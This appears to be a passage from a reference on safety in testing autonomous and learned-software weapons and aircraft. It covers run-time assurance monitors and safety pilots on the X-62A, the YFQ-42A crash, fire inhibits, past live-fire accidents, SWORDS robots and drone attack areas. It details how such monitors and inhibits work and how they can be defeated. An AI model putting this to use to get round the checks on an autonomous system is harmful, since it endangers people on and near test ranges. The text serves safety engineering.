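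Hobbs and colleagues add that verification does not get harder as the untrusted controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This is especially useful for learned software, which a team could retrain overnight and fly the next day behind the same monitor. ASTM has published a standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft, so a range does not have to invent its own criteria.

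This argument is convincing for the limits engineers can write down, but verification applies only to a model of the vehicle. The model behind Guardrails left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point, and simplifying the controls was enough to cause the small overshoots. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, and they still want some confidence in the untrusted controller.

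Changes to the aircraft, unlike changes to its software, can make the monitor's setting unsafe. If a heavy rocket hung under the diving drone limits its pull-up to 2.5 g, the drone needs 280 meters to recover, and a monitor still set for 150 meters would switch 130 meters too late.

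## Safety pilots

A safety pilot is a person, on board or at a remote station, whose job is to take control from the system under test. The pilot can react to anything that looks wrong, while a run-time assurance monitor reacts only to the limits that engineers wrote into it. The range safety officer can end a flight, but a safety pilot tries to save the aircraft by flying it.

A safety pilot has to detect that the vehicle is doing something dangerous, decide whether to intervene, and take over if necessary. Deciding is often the slowest step, because an odd turn by an autonomous vehicle may be correct. A pilot who waits to find out may intervene too late, but intervening at every odd turn ruins test points unnecessarily.

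When a safety pilot would have little time to react, test teams make the decision before the flight by fixing a rule, such as stopping when two aircraft come within 1,000 feet of each other. The pilot then only has to notice the breach and act. When there is too little time even for that, equipment has to notice, decide and act.

### The X-62A and its safety trips

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 that carried Guardrails, at Edwards. Learned software began flying the jet in December 2022 as part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA (2023) reported that software from four organizations had flown, with a safety pilot on board "to take control if anything went awry". Using this jet let DARPA skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more.

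The jet's main protection is a set of "safety trips" that are older than the learned software. They date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the jet then handles like an ordinary F-16. The trips also confine experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, so the pilot has room to recover.

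The trips are therefore a run-time assurance monitor that hands control to a person. The pilot doesn't have to spot the danger, and receives an aircraft that is already recovering. The pilot does have to know when to leave a recovery alone, because after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better", as Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current.

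Gray also said that every flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, even though the software was "completely unproven". He attributed this to the school leaving the trips unchanged. The unchanged trips mattered because the learned software kept changing. The team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that engineers uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off and the crew switched between versions in the air.

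In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came as close as 2,000 feet (610 meters) at 1,200 miles per hour.

### What officials said about takeovers

Kohler reported that the safety pilots, who could disengage the software independently, never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's program manager, Ryan Hefron, said the crew never had to take control during the earlier flights either. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA claimed the software broke none of the training rules that keep human pilots safe.

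These claims leave out automatic trips. A trip takes control from the software without anyone touching a switch, so a flight with several trips could still count as one in which no pilot intervened. Officials did not publish the number of trips, which would be the more useful figure.

Even 21 flights with no takeovers would be limited evidence. By the formula used earlier for flight termination systems, the true takeover rate could still be up to 13% of flights at 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that all the flights tested the same software, which they did not.

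Hefron withheld the win-loss record for "national security reasons", Defense One reported. Without it, the safety claim is harder to judge, because software that avoids the fight can easily follow the rules. The simulation results hint that this software did not avoid the fight. Hefron said it consistently beat human pilots there, though at first nothing in the simulation stopped it from overloading the airframe. The team added that limit before the live flights.

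Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied software, reports that its software had to win more than 90% of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones before flying. Pilots in early flights still found the software too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. Engineers then trained it to limit its closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft. A pilot can notice this kind of problem even when none of the 200 limits is broken, which is the best argument for having an experienced person on board.

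### About one second from contact

At 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft close 1,760 feet every second. If the jets had been flying straight at each other from 2,000 feet apart, they would have had

2,000 ÷ 1,760 = 1.14 seconds

before they hit. This treats the reported speed as the closing speed, which is the likelier reading, because each jet would then be flying at a plausible 600 miles per hour. If each was flying at 1,200, the time would be 0.57 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the speed as Mach 2, without saying whether that was for one jet or both.

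Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the best pilot needs "a few tenths of a second" to act, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The table shows how far the X-62A could climb out of the way in the time left after that delay, on the generous assumption that it accelerates upward at 5 g the instant the delay ends.

| Who reacts | Delay | Height gained before contact |
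|---|---|---|
| A computer | 0.1 s | 26 m |
| A pilot on board who is expecting trouble | 0.3 s | 17 m |
| The same pilot on the ground, using a satellite link | 0.8 s | 3 m |
| A pilot on board who first has to decide whether something is wrong | 1.0 s | 0.5 m |

An F-16 is about 5 meters tall, so only the first two would avoid a collision. Real jets also need time to pitch up, and allowing half a second for that would cut the alert pilot's 17 meters to 3, so a safety pilot adds almost no protection at this distance.

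The real passes were probably safer than this. The jets came no closer than 2,000 feet (610 meters), so they were presumably flying past each other at least that far apart. To hit the other jet, the software would have had to turn into it. At 600 miles per hour, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 815 meters, and moving 610 meters sideways takes about 4 seconds. An alert safety pilot can respond effectively in that time, so the planned spacing protected the crews more than anybody's reflexes did. The pilot can help most by calling off a pass earlier, when it starts badly.

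The stopping rules also differ in how much time they give the pilot to react. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Two jets flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each would cover 1,000 feet in 0.57 seconds, so a pilot who waited for the breach could not prevent the crash. The altitude rule leaves more time. A jet diving vertically at 600 miles per hour needs about 1,800 meters to pull out at 5 g. If the 10,000 feet (3,050 meters) is height above the ground, the pilot has about 4.5 seconds to react before the recovery must begin.

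Kendall concluded that a person who tries to intervene in combat will lose. For the safety pilot, this means that spacing and automatic equipment have to protect against collisions in a close pass. Gray's comparison with ordinary F-16 flying also includes the hazards that anyone who practices dogfighting faces. Valpiani noted that F-16 and F/A-18 crews had been in dozens of midair collisions over the previous few decades.

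### What a person on board rules out

The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin flew a second kind of test on the X-62A in the fall of 2025, in a project called Have Remy. Software trained by machine learning had to dodge simulated missiles. The crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and a version of the software on a tablet, and pressed "go", according to the magazine Aerospace America. They took back the controls once the aircraft had dodged the missile, been hit in the simulation or exceeded a safety limit.

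Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports about six flights, with at least five versions of the software and more than 100 test points. The team tested whether behavior learned in simulation would carry over to the real jet, and concluded that it did. Some of the missiles were impossible to dodge, so the number of hits would be a poor measure of the software's performance. How often the software exceeded a safety limit would be a better measure, but neither account gives that figure.

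The software sometimes flew in ways the crew did not expect. Once, to go left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g before the jet dived. James Wang, the flight test engineer on board, called one flight "extremely nauseating". The crew had to be on board to learn how this felt, but their presence also limits what the software may try. An uncrewed jet could maneuver much harder without hurting anyone.

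Other restrictions come from the pilot's role as the last safeguard. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a hypothetical test in which a wingman flown by learned software joins up with a piloted aircraft. They allowed flights only in daylight and clear weather, so the test would not show how the software performs at night or in cloud. If outside traffic came close, the safety pilot would take over until it had gone.

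The pilot's comfort affected the design of the safety equipment. Singletary and colleagues set Guardrails' load limits to spare the pilot discomfort and avoid setting off the safety trips, and they wanted it to change the commands slowly enough that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt. Without a pilot on board, a monitor could wait longer and then recover more sharply.

The biggest restriction is that a range will not fire a live missile at a jet with two people in it to test whether the software can evade it. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot noted that the X-62A also lacked real-world sensors, a contested environment and an uncooperative adversary. The sensor gap has since begun to close. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the target in the HAVE HEAT intercepts was a live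 T-38 training jet, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, a jet with no cockpit, for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters. On April 6, 2026, one crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

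The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, the point at which it balances, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). An autopilot with the wrong center of gravity can move the control surfaces too far or not far enough. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a newly designed, high-performance one. General Atomics changed the software, and a joint review with the Air Force accepted the fix. On May 21, 45 days after the crash, the company announced that the aircraft was flying again.

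General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the crash, quotes a company spokesman as saying that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". The company did not name the procedures or safeguards, or say whether anyone tried to take control or end the flight. The evident protections were the empty aircraft and the desert location. Neither required anyone to react, which was an advantage so soon after takeoff, since an aircraft 100 meters up and sinking at 20 meters per second reaches the ground in 5 seconds.

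A safety pilot on board might have felt the nose responding wrongly and corrected it, but only with a way of flying the jet that did not depend on the faulty calculation. The X-62A has one because its safety trips return it to ordinary F-16 handling, which has been used for decades. A new design has no such history. In the X-62A's missile-evasion tests, the crew also took off by hand and started the software only once in the air.

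The crash destroyed a prototype and set the program back about six weeks. If a pilot had been aboard, the same fault could have killed someone. Removing the pilot therefore makes a failure much less serious, but it also lets a program fly an autopilot that nobody would yet trust with a crew.

By December 1, 2026, a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The missile weighs about 160 kilograms, so releasing it instantly changes the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The autopilot got both quantities wrong in April, so the launch was a demanding test of the repaired software as well as the weapon.

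### Safety pilots on the ground

A remote safety pilot can take control of an aircraft that has no cockpit, but performs each of the three steps less well than a pilot on board would.

Link delay affects both how soon a remote safety pilot detects a fault and how well the pilot can take over. Over a geostationary satellite link, half a second passes before the pilot sees the result of a command, and a jet flying at 250 meters per second covers 125 meters in that time. The delay also makes manual flying harder. A pilot who sees the nose still dropping pulls up again before the first correction is visible, and the aircraft then responds to both. A direct radio link nearly eliminates the delay, which is a reason to keep early tests within sight of the ground antenna.

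The link can also fail altogether, leaving the vehicle without a safety pilot. The X-62A's switch is on board, so its crew can disengage the software even if every radio fails.

A remote pilot also has a limited view. The camera may point forward while the danger comes from the side, and the pilot can't feel a drop or a sudden roll. In the negative-g turn over Edwards, the crew knew at once that something odd was happening, but a remote pilot would have had to notice a number on a display. Even a pilot who sees the problem may fail to fix it. In the NASA Safeguard test described earlier, the safety pilot was trying to regain control of a drifting drone when the boundary monitor cut the drone's power.

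Attention is hardest to keep when the software works well. If it needs a takeover once in 100 flight hours and the pilot watches for four hours a day, 25 working days pass between takeovers. A pilot who looks away for 5 seconds in every minute has an 8% chance of missing the start of a fault. A second person with the same habits would cut the chance that both are looking away to 0.7% if their lapses were independent, but two bored people in the same room may well start talking and look away at the same time.

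When one operator watches several vehicles, as in swarm tests, lapses are more likely. The operator also has less time to understand what each vehicle is doing, and so decides more slowly.

Have Remy had a better arrangement, which remote tests could copy. The crew flew more than 100 test points in about six flights, or around 17 per flight, and took back the controls at the end of each one. The pilots got constant practice at taking over, and they knew when each risky period began because they had started it themselves. A remote pilot has neither advantage on long flights in which the software does everything. Teams planning such flights should assume that the pilot will sometimes miss the fault, and clear enough ground for that case.

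## Fire inhibits and armed ground robots

A fire inhibit is any device or rule that physically or logically prevents a weapon from firing, and a live-fire test normally has several. Geofences, run-time assurance monitors and safety pilots control where a vehicle goes and how it moves, but they do not stop its weapon from firing, so a robot in its planned position can still shoot someone standing beside the range road.

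### How each inhibit works

On a remotely operated machine gun, an electric actuator pulls the trigger. With **separated power**, the actuator's current comes through a circuit that the robot's computer cannot connect by itself. A technician connects it with a plug or key at the gun, after everyone else has moved behind the firing line. Until then, fire commands from the software have no effect.

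A chafed wire can carry current around an open switch in the firing circuit, so designers put one switch in the supply wire and another in the return wire. The second switch gives no protection against an error in a program that operates both, a limitation it shares with the duplicate equipment in a flight termination system.

Cutting the power also cannot stop every gun. A worn part can keep a machine gun firing after the trigger is released, until the ammunition runs out or somebody breaks the belt. Loading a belt of ten rounds instead of 200 is a simple way to limit how many rounds a runaway gun can fire.

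A safe-and-arm device sits inside a munition and keeps the small, sensitive explosive that starts the detonation apart from the main charge. It brings them together only after it senses conditions that a real launch produces, such as strong acceleration lasting a set time. If a rocket accelerates at 400 meters per second squared and its device needs half a second of that acceleration, the warhead arms ½ × 400 × 0.5² = 50 meters from the launcher. This protects the crew from a warhead exploding on the rail. It does not prevent a launch or stop a rocket fired at the wrong target from arming.

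Bullets have no such device. A bomb dropped from a drone has no launch acceleration to sense, so designers of small drone weapons have to find other signals. If one of those signals is an electronic command, the software may be able to send it.

**Mechanical stops and no-fire sectors.** A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that keeps the gun from turning or tilting past a set angle. A no-fire sector lets the gun point in a forbidden direction but cuts the firing power while it points there.

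A no-fire sector has to be much wider than whatever it protects. Suppose a control station 20 meters wide stands 300 meters from the gun, so it spans about 4 degrees as seen from the gun. If the turret turns at 40 degrees per second and cutting the power takes 0.1 seconds, the gun turns 4 degrees while still able to fire. With 3 degrees of error in the measured heading, the sector needs 7 extra degrees on each side, for a total of about 18 degrees.

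Mechanical stops are fixed to the robot, so they limit where the gun points relative to the robot, not the ground. If the robot turns 90 degrees, its permitted arc turns with it, perhaps onto the control station. A moving robot therefore needs a no-fire sector based on a compass or satellite heading, usually enforced by software. Otherwise the range has to keep the robot from turning.

**Software permissions.** Before passing on a fire command, a program can check that the target is of an approved type, that it lies inside an approved area, and that the radio link is up. These checks can cover conditions that a mechanical device cannot. But they fail if the computer running them fails or if their data is wrong or missing, which is the reason to put them in a separate monitor.

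**Human consent** is the requirement that a person agree before the weapon fires. The consent switch can be part of the firing circuit, or it can send a message that the software is supposed to obey. Only a switch in the firing circuit physically prevents a shot without consent. Consent sent by radio is always a message, so the receiver should be separate from the computer that picks targets, as it is for flight termination.

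| Inhibit | If the software wrongly orders a shot | What else can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing power physically disconnected | Prevents it | Stray current; a gun that keeps firing without current |
| Safe-and-arm device | Does not stop the launch, and a full launch arms the warhead | A launch signal that the software can imitate |
| Mechanical stop | Limits the direction of the shot | A robot that turns; a broken stop |
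| No-fire sector | Limits the direction if separate hardware cuts the power | Wrong heading data |
| Software permission | Prevents it only if separate from the faulty program | Wrong position or target data |
| Human consent | Prevents it if the consent switch is outside the software's control | A person who is hurried or misled by the display |

Disconnecting power is the most dependable item in the table, but power must be reconnected before a live shot. A two-hour event may need the gun armed for only two minutes, so leaving it unplugged the rest of the time removes over 98% of the exposure. During those two minutes, people's safety depends on where the gun can point, on consent, and on the cleared ground.

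### Two live-fire accidents

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets without a separate human decision for each one. On October 10, 1989, USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast. In the usual account, the gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Rounds struck another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding another sailor.

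If that account is right, the software did roughly what its designers intended, since the target was still airborne and moving. The firing power was on because the exercise required it. The gun's built-in stops protect only its own ship. A person watching could have ordered a halt, but a Phalanx of that period fired about 50 rounds per second, so it would have fired about 50 more rounds if that person had taken one second to react.

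Limits on where the gun could fire would have been better protection. As the drone fell, the gun had to lower its aim, and rounds that would have passed over a ship began to arrive at bridge height. A lower limit on the gun's elevation would have stopped the firing earlier, as would a rule against firing on any bearing with a ship behind the target. Like the ring around the Chancellorsville, a no-fire sector around the Iwo Jima would have had to move with the ship.

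On October 12, 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatla army training area in South Africa, a twin-barreled 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun swung away from its target and fired toward soldiers at neighboring guns, killing nine and injuring more than ten. The gun was computerized, and early reports raised the possibility of a software fault. The South African military later mainly blamed a small broken pin in the mechanism that turned the gun.

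On that explanation, a strong metal stop would have helped because it works whatever is driving the gun, and so would a separate switch that cut the firing power outside the permitted arc. A software permission that checked only the target or the fire command would not have helped. Human consent was of little use once firing had begun, because a gun turning at 60 degrees per second points at a neighbor directly beside it within 1.5 seconds, and this type fires about 18 rounds per second.

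Both accidents happened in training exercises with equipment already in service. Neither gun used machine-learned software or had to choose between a soldier and a target. Live rounds went in a direction nobody had cleared. Limits on where the guns could point would have addressed that directly, and would have been easier to check beforehand than the behavior of the fire-control computer.

### The SWORDS robots

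SWORDS was a small tracked robot with an M249 light machine gun, which a soldier aimed and fired from a remote terminal. Foster-Miller based it on the company's Talon bomb-disposal robot. Its full name was Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System, although the wording varies between sources. The Army sent three to Iraq in June 2007, but they never patrolled the streets as their makers had hoped.

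*Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, by Magnuson in National Defense magazine, reports why the Army sidelined the robots. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat programs, told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in the spring of 2008 that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the speed of an "urgent needs" program, which had left too little time for thorough engineering.

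Foster-Miller's Robert Quinn told Magnuson about a different obstacle. He said that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with combat missions for safety reasons, but also that nobody had worked out tactics for armed robots, and nobody could without more robots to train with. The armed robots in Iraq sat in fixed positions behind sandbags, and Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod".

The story grew as other outlets retold it. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* was an obvious joke about a mutiny put down by alert troops, but its headline was easy to take literally. The headline also placed the incident in Iraq, which Fahey's quoted words did not. Popular Mechanics wrote that the Army had "yanked" the robots, then published a correction.

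In its reply, reported in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, Foster-Miller counted three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the other case, a motor burned out and the robot slid backward down a hill. Engineers added double soldering and redundant circuits in response to the electrical faults. Fahey then confirmed by email that SWORDS was still deployed.

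Foster-Miller had a product to defend, but its explanation is plausible and nobody appears to have contradicted the causes it gave. The number of cases is less certain. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a robot's chassis had moved on its own during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment, whereas Fahey had spoken of the turret. This may have been one of Foster-Miller's three cases, but if it happened after certification, there were at least four.

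| Claim | What supports or contradicts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some part of a robot moved without a command | Fahey, Foster-Miller and Magnuson agree | Documented |
| A robot fired by itself | Fahey denied it, and no account of an actual shot supports it | Unsupported |
| Robots turned on US troops in Iraq | The Register's joking version; Foster-Miller placed every movement before certification | Exaggerated |
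| The Army withdrew the robots in early 2008 | Fahey's email and Popular Mechanics' correction contradict it | Wrong |
| The robots stayed in fixed positions | Quinn and Magnuson agree | Documented |
| The turret, not the chassis, caused the loss of trust | Accounts differ | Unresolved |

*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, quotes the Army's brief account, which the deputy manager of the robotics project office gave to Popular Mechanics. According to the statement, soldiers had used the three robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not fired the guns in combat. Technical issues remained, and the program had no funding at the time. Shay adds that the Army never publicly stated exactly what had happened.

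### Why an unwanted movement matters

Gizmodo's writer argued that the robot could not fire without a direct order, and that it would take an unlikely series of malfunctions for it to turn on friendly troops and shoot. That is correct for two separate faults. Suppose the turret moves uncommanded once in 1,000 hours, and the gun receives a false fire signal once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both occurring within the same 10 seconds is about

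0.001 × 0.00001 × (10 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 3 in 100 billion per hour.

A movement while the operator is deliberately firing is far more likely than the double fault. If the operator fires 1% of the time, it happens once in 100,000 hours, several hundred thousand times as often. No fire inhibit based on consent would stop it, because the operator has already consented.

An M249 fires about 13 rounds per second. If its turret swings at 30 degrees per second and the operator takes one second to notice and release the trigger, those 13 rounds spread over a 30-degree arc, which is 52 meters wide at 100 meters. So the officers had good reason to worry about a robot that moved by itself, even though the newspaper version of the story was silly.

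The sandbags were a reasonable precaution against this hazard. When the chassis is held still, a robot's mechanical stops limit where the gun can point relative to the ground, and a chassis fault cannot swing it toward friendly troops. This also shrinks the hazard area. An M249 bullet can travel about 3.6 kilometers, so a gun that might fire in any direction needs a clear circle of 41 square kilometers, ten times the size of the Muscatatuck range. A gun limited to a 30-degree arc needs about 3.4 square kilometers, not counting margins for ricochets and aiming error.

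Quinn's objection still holds, because a robot that can't move offers little more than a tripod at a higher price. Range tests involve a similar tradeoff. Testers can safely test the gun and the remote controls from a fixed position, but they learn nothing about shooting while the robot drives over rough ground, where most of the new hazards are.

### What the episode did to later programs

Fahey had warned that a serious accident could keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. The Register's shorter quotation left out the part about fielding, which made it easier to mistake his warning for an account of past events. SWORDS hurt nobody, but a delay like the one he warned of followed anyway. The Army had authorized 80 more robots, but its acquisition office never requested the money. Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson found no armed ground robot in the US inventory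 and no established Army or Marine Corps program to buy one.

QinetiQ, which had bought Foster-Miller, built a successor to SWORDS called MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. Shay describes it as safer and easier to control than its predecessor. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory funded it, and in 2010 the robot performed as planned in a demonstration in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia. Such a demonstration can show that the gun and the controls work, but it gives little information about a fault that appears once in hundreds of hours.

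Magnuson treats SWORDS as an early example of a technology abandoned because of distrust. The timing fits, but there were other obstacles. Quinn cited a lack of tactics, and the project office cited a lack of money. Shay opposed armed ground robots because she thought they would make violations of the laws of war more likely, undermine counterinsurgency, and conflict with the military's professional ethic, none of which better wiring would fix. She also noted that each robot needed its own operator, so it would not save personnel. With so many possible causes, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from a few uncommanded movements.

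The episode supports a narrower lesson for test teams, that a public account of the faults and fixes at the time would have left less room for the mutiny story. Foster-Miller could name a cause for each movement, and the Army had certified the robot, but the reported demonstration in front of senior officers seems to have mattered more.

### Armed ground robots and their rules in 2026

European countries are now testing armed ground robots together. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from the Norwegian defense research institute FFI, describes an exercise in early February on a live-fire range in Norway. Norway contributed a weapon station and drone radar from the manufacturer Kongsberg, mounted on THeMIS, a tracked robot made by Milrem Robotics in Estonia. The project's final demonstration was planned for Italy in autumn 2026.

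In the full scenario, several robots attack an intruder and shoot down enemy drones along the way, while a larger robot supports them with a mortar. Their operators sit in an armored vehicle several kilometers away. The February event covered only parts of this scenario.

Distance protects the operators, but it removes some of the older safeguards. An operator several kilometers away can't see a soldier who has walked up behind the robot unless a camera is pointed there. A technician also has to stand next to the gun to insert or remove a plug, including after a misfire, when the gun may still hold a live round. Operators therefore need a remote way to cut the firing power, and people approaching the robot need a way to confirm that the power is off without relying on the robot's own report.

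Shooting at drones creates the same problem as on the El Paso. A gun following a falling drone lowers its aim toward the ground, where other robots and their crews may be. A minimum elevation limit would prevent that, but it would also prevent the gun from shooting at ground targets. A team that wants to test against both drones and ground targets needs either two modes with a physical switch between them or separate test days.

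The drone standards used earlier in this reference concern aircraft, so they do not settle these questions. In the United States, the Army's ordinary range rules govern a ground robot's live-fire test and set the shape and size of the danger zone for each weapon. MIL-STD-882E, the military's general standard for system safety, covers the robot's design.

Under that standard, software needs the most rigorous checks when it has direct, unsupervised control over a hazard, and fewer when independent safeguards or a person must complete the action. A hardware inhibit therefore reduces the evidence a developer needs about the software, which is a practical reason to include one. The reduced requirement can also tempt a developer to count a weak safeguard as independent, such as a consent button whose signal passes through the targeting computer.

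Defense Department Directive 3000.09 also covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input.

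There is no equivalent international rule. A United Nations expert group concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgment and control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. States were due to review its recommendations in Geneva in November 2026.

### Attack areas drawn by people

An attack area is a region that people mark on a map, and the weapon may not strike outside it. Unlike a geofence, it limits where the weapon may hit. A person approves the place and type of target in advance, and the software picks the specific object to strike.

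An operator can authorize a strike well before the weapon hits. In a January 2026 test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator directed three armed drones at three separate targets at the same time, according to Auterion (2026), which supplied the control software. The operator assigned the objectives and authorized the strikes (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). If checking one target takes 10 seconds and all three drones strike together after the last check, the operator's view of the first target is at least 20 seconds old at impact. A truck driving at 10 meters per second could have moved 200 meters in that time.

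The Swedish test was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a program for a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors. The startup Scaleout Systems supplied the software that picked the target. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the vehicles it found, flew to an armored engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. Tom's Hardware reported that the whole mission took less than 320 seconds. People set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over.

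How the attack area worked is much less clear. According to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone relied on a human-drawn map, but the headline doesn't specify the map's purpose. The map may have marked where the drone could strike, but it could equally have marked where to search or helped the drone find its position without satellite navigation. Only the first use would be a fire inhibit.

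Scaleout's own accounts emphasize the software's independence. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* lists target selection "based on mission requirements" and operation without a continuous radio link among the features of the ALMA demonstration. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes in more detail a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, in snow and fog at −18°C, and does not mention a human-drawn attack area. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate event from the ALMA demonstration, and the targets listed for Karlskoga are launcher, command and radar vehicles instead of an engineering vehicle. The Karlskoga account is good evidence of how Scaleout's software works, but it can't establish what limits applied in the ALMA strike.

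Several features of that software bear on how a range should draw and enforce an attack area:

- It can change targets in flight. The software updates its ranking continuously, so a vehicle that scores higher can replace the one it was pursuing without anyone approving the change.
- It remembers a target it has lost. The drone flies to the last known position and looks again, by which time the vehicle may have left the area.
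- It estimates where the target is from the camera image. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5% to 5% for single frames, and 1 to 2 meters after combining many of them.

The check therefore has to happen again immediately before release, using the predicted impact point. A bomb dropped from 100 meters by a drone flying at 20 meters per second, the approximate speed in the Karlskoga test, falls for 4.5 seconds and lands about 90 meters ahead, ignoring air resistance. A check of the drone's position could pass even though the bomb would land outside the box.

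The edge also needs a buffer. Suppose the warhead's fragments are dangerous to 200 meters, the drone's own position is off by 30 meters because satellite navigation is jammed, the target estimate is off by 25 meters (5% at a distance of 500 meters), and the bomb misses by 5 meters. The nearest unprotected person then has to be at least

200 + 30 + 25 + 5 = 260 meters

outside the attack area. Most of that comes from the warhead, so replacing it with an inert one would shrink the buffer far more than better navigation would.

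People can also walk into the box after the start button is pressed. At 1.5 meters per second, somebody 480 meters from the target could reach it in 320 seconds. For a test like ALMA, the range would need guards or cameras on every approach to the box for the entire flight, and a way to call off the strike.

The standby pilot could veto a weapon release, but only over a working radio link. The ALMA drone did not need communication to finish its mission, a capability the program wants for battlefields where the enemy jams radios. A test that jammed the link would demonstrate this capability more convincingly, but it would also disable the pilot's veto. For such a test, the range would need a separate receiver on an unjammed frequency, as with flight termination, but connected to the release mechanism.

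With such a receiver and a separate monitor that allows release only inside the attack area, the limit would still work if the targeting software chose a vehicle outside the area. It would not help if someone entered the wrong coordinates, or if the monitor and the drone relied on the same wrong position. Every vehicle inside the area that the software might mistake for the target has to be empty.

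## Inert, telemetry and surrogate munitions

Besides using fire inhibits to limit when a weapon can fire and where it can go, a test team can change the weapon so that it does less harm after release. An inert munition looks and flies like the real weapon but has no explosive in its warhead. Teams use several versions of it for tests that fall between a purely simulated shot and a live explosion.

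### From simulated shot to live warhead

An attack has six parts. The system finds possible targets, chooses one, releases the weapon and guides it to the target. The fuze then sets off the warhead at the right moment, and the explosion has its effect. Each step in the table uses a more realistic weapon than the step before.

| Step | What happens | Parts it exercises | Parts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
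| Simulated shot | A computer calculates whether a missile would have hit | Finding, choosing | Releasing, guiding, fuzing, effect |
| Captive carry | The weapon stays on the aircraft | Finding, choosing, the data link between aircraft and weapon | Releasing, guiding, fuzing, effect |
| Inert release | The weapon leaves the aircraft without explosive | Releasing, and guiding if the weapon can steer | Fuzing, effect |
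| Telemetry round | Instruments replace the warhead and radio data to the ground | Releasing, guiding, the timing of the fuze | Effect |
| Surrogate warhead | A harmless or much smaller charge marks the hit | Releasing, guiding, sometimes fuzing | Most of the effect |
| Live warhead on an unoccupied target | The weapon explodes | All six | Anything that depends on people being at the target |

Testing how a system finds and chooses targets depends more on the target than on the weapon. A team can take a simulated shot at a crewed jet that is trying hard to escape, because no missile is fired. If the team fires a real missile, the target has to be a drone, an empty vehicle or a digital target, which exists only as data. Tests with more realistic weapons therefore tend to use less realistic targets.

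A telemetry round transmits data on its movements in flight and on when its fuze would have set off the warhead. At a closing speed of 1,000 meters per second between missile and target, a fuze that acts 5 milliseconds late puts the explosion 5 meters from its intended point. The safe-and-arm device can also stay in the round, so the test team can check that it arms at the right distance.

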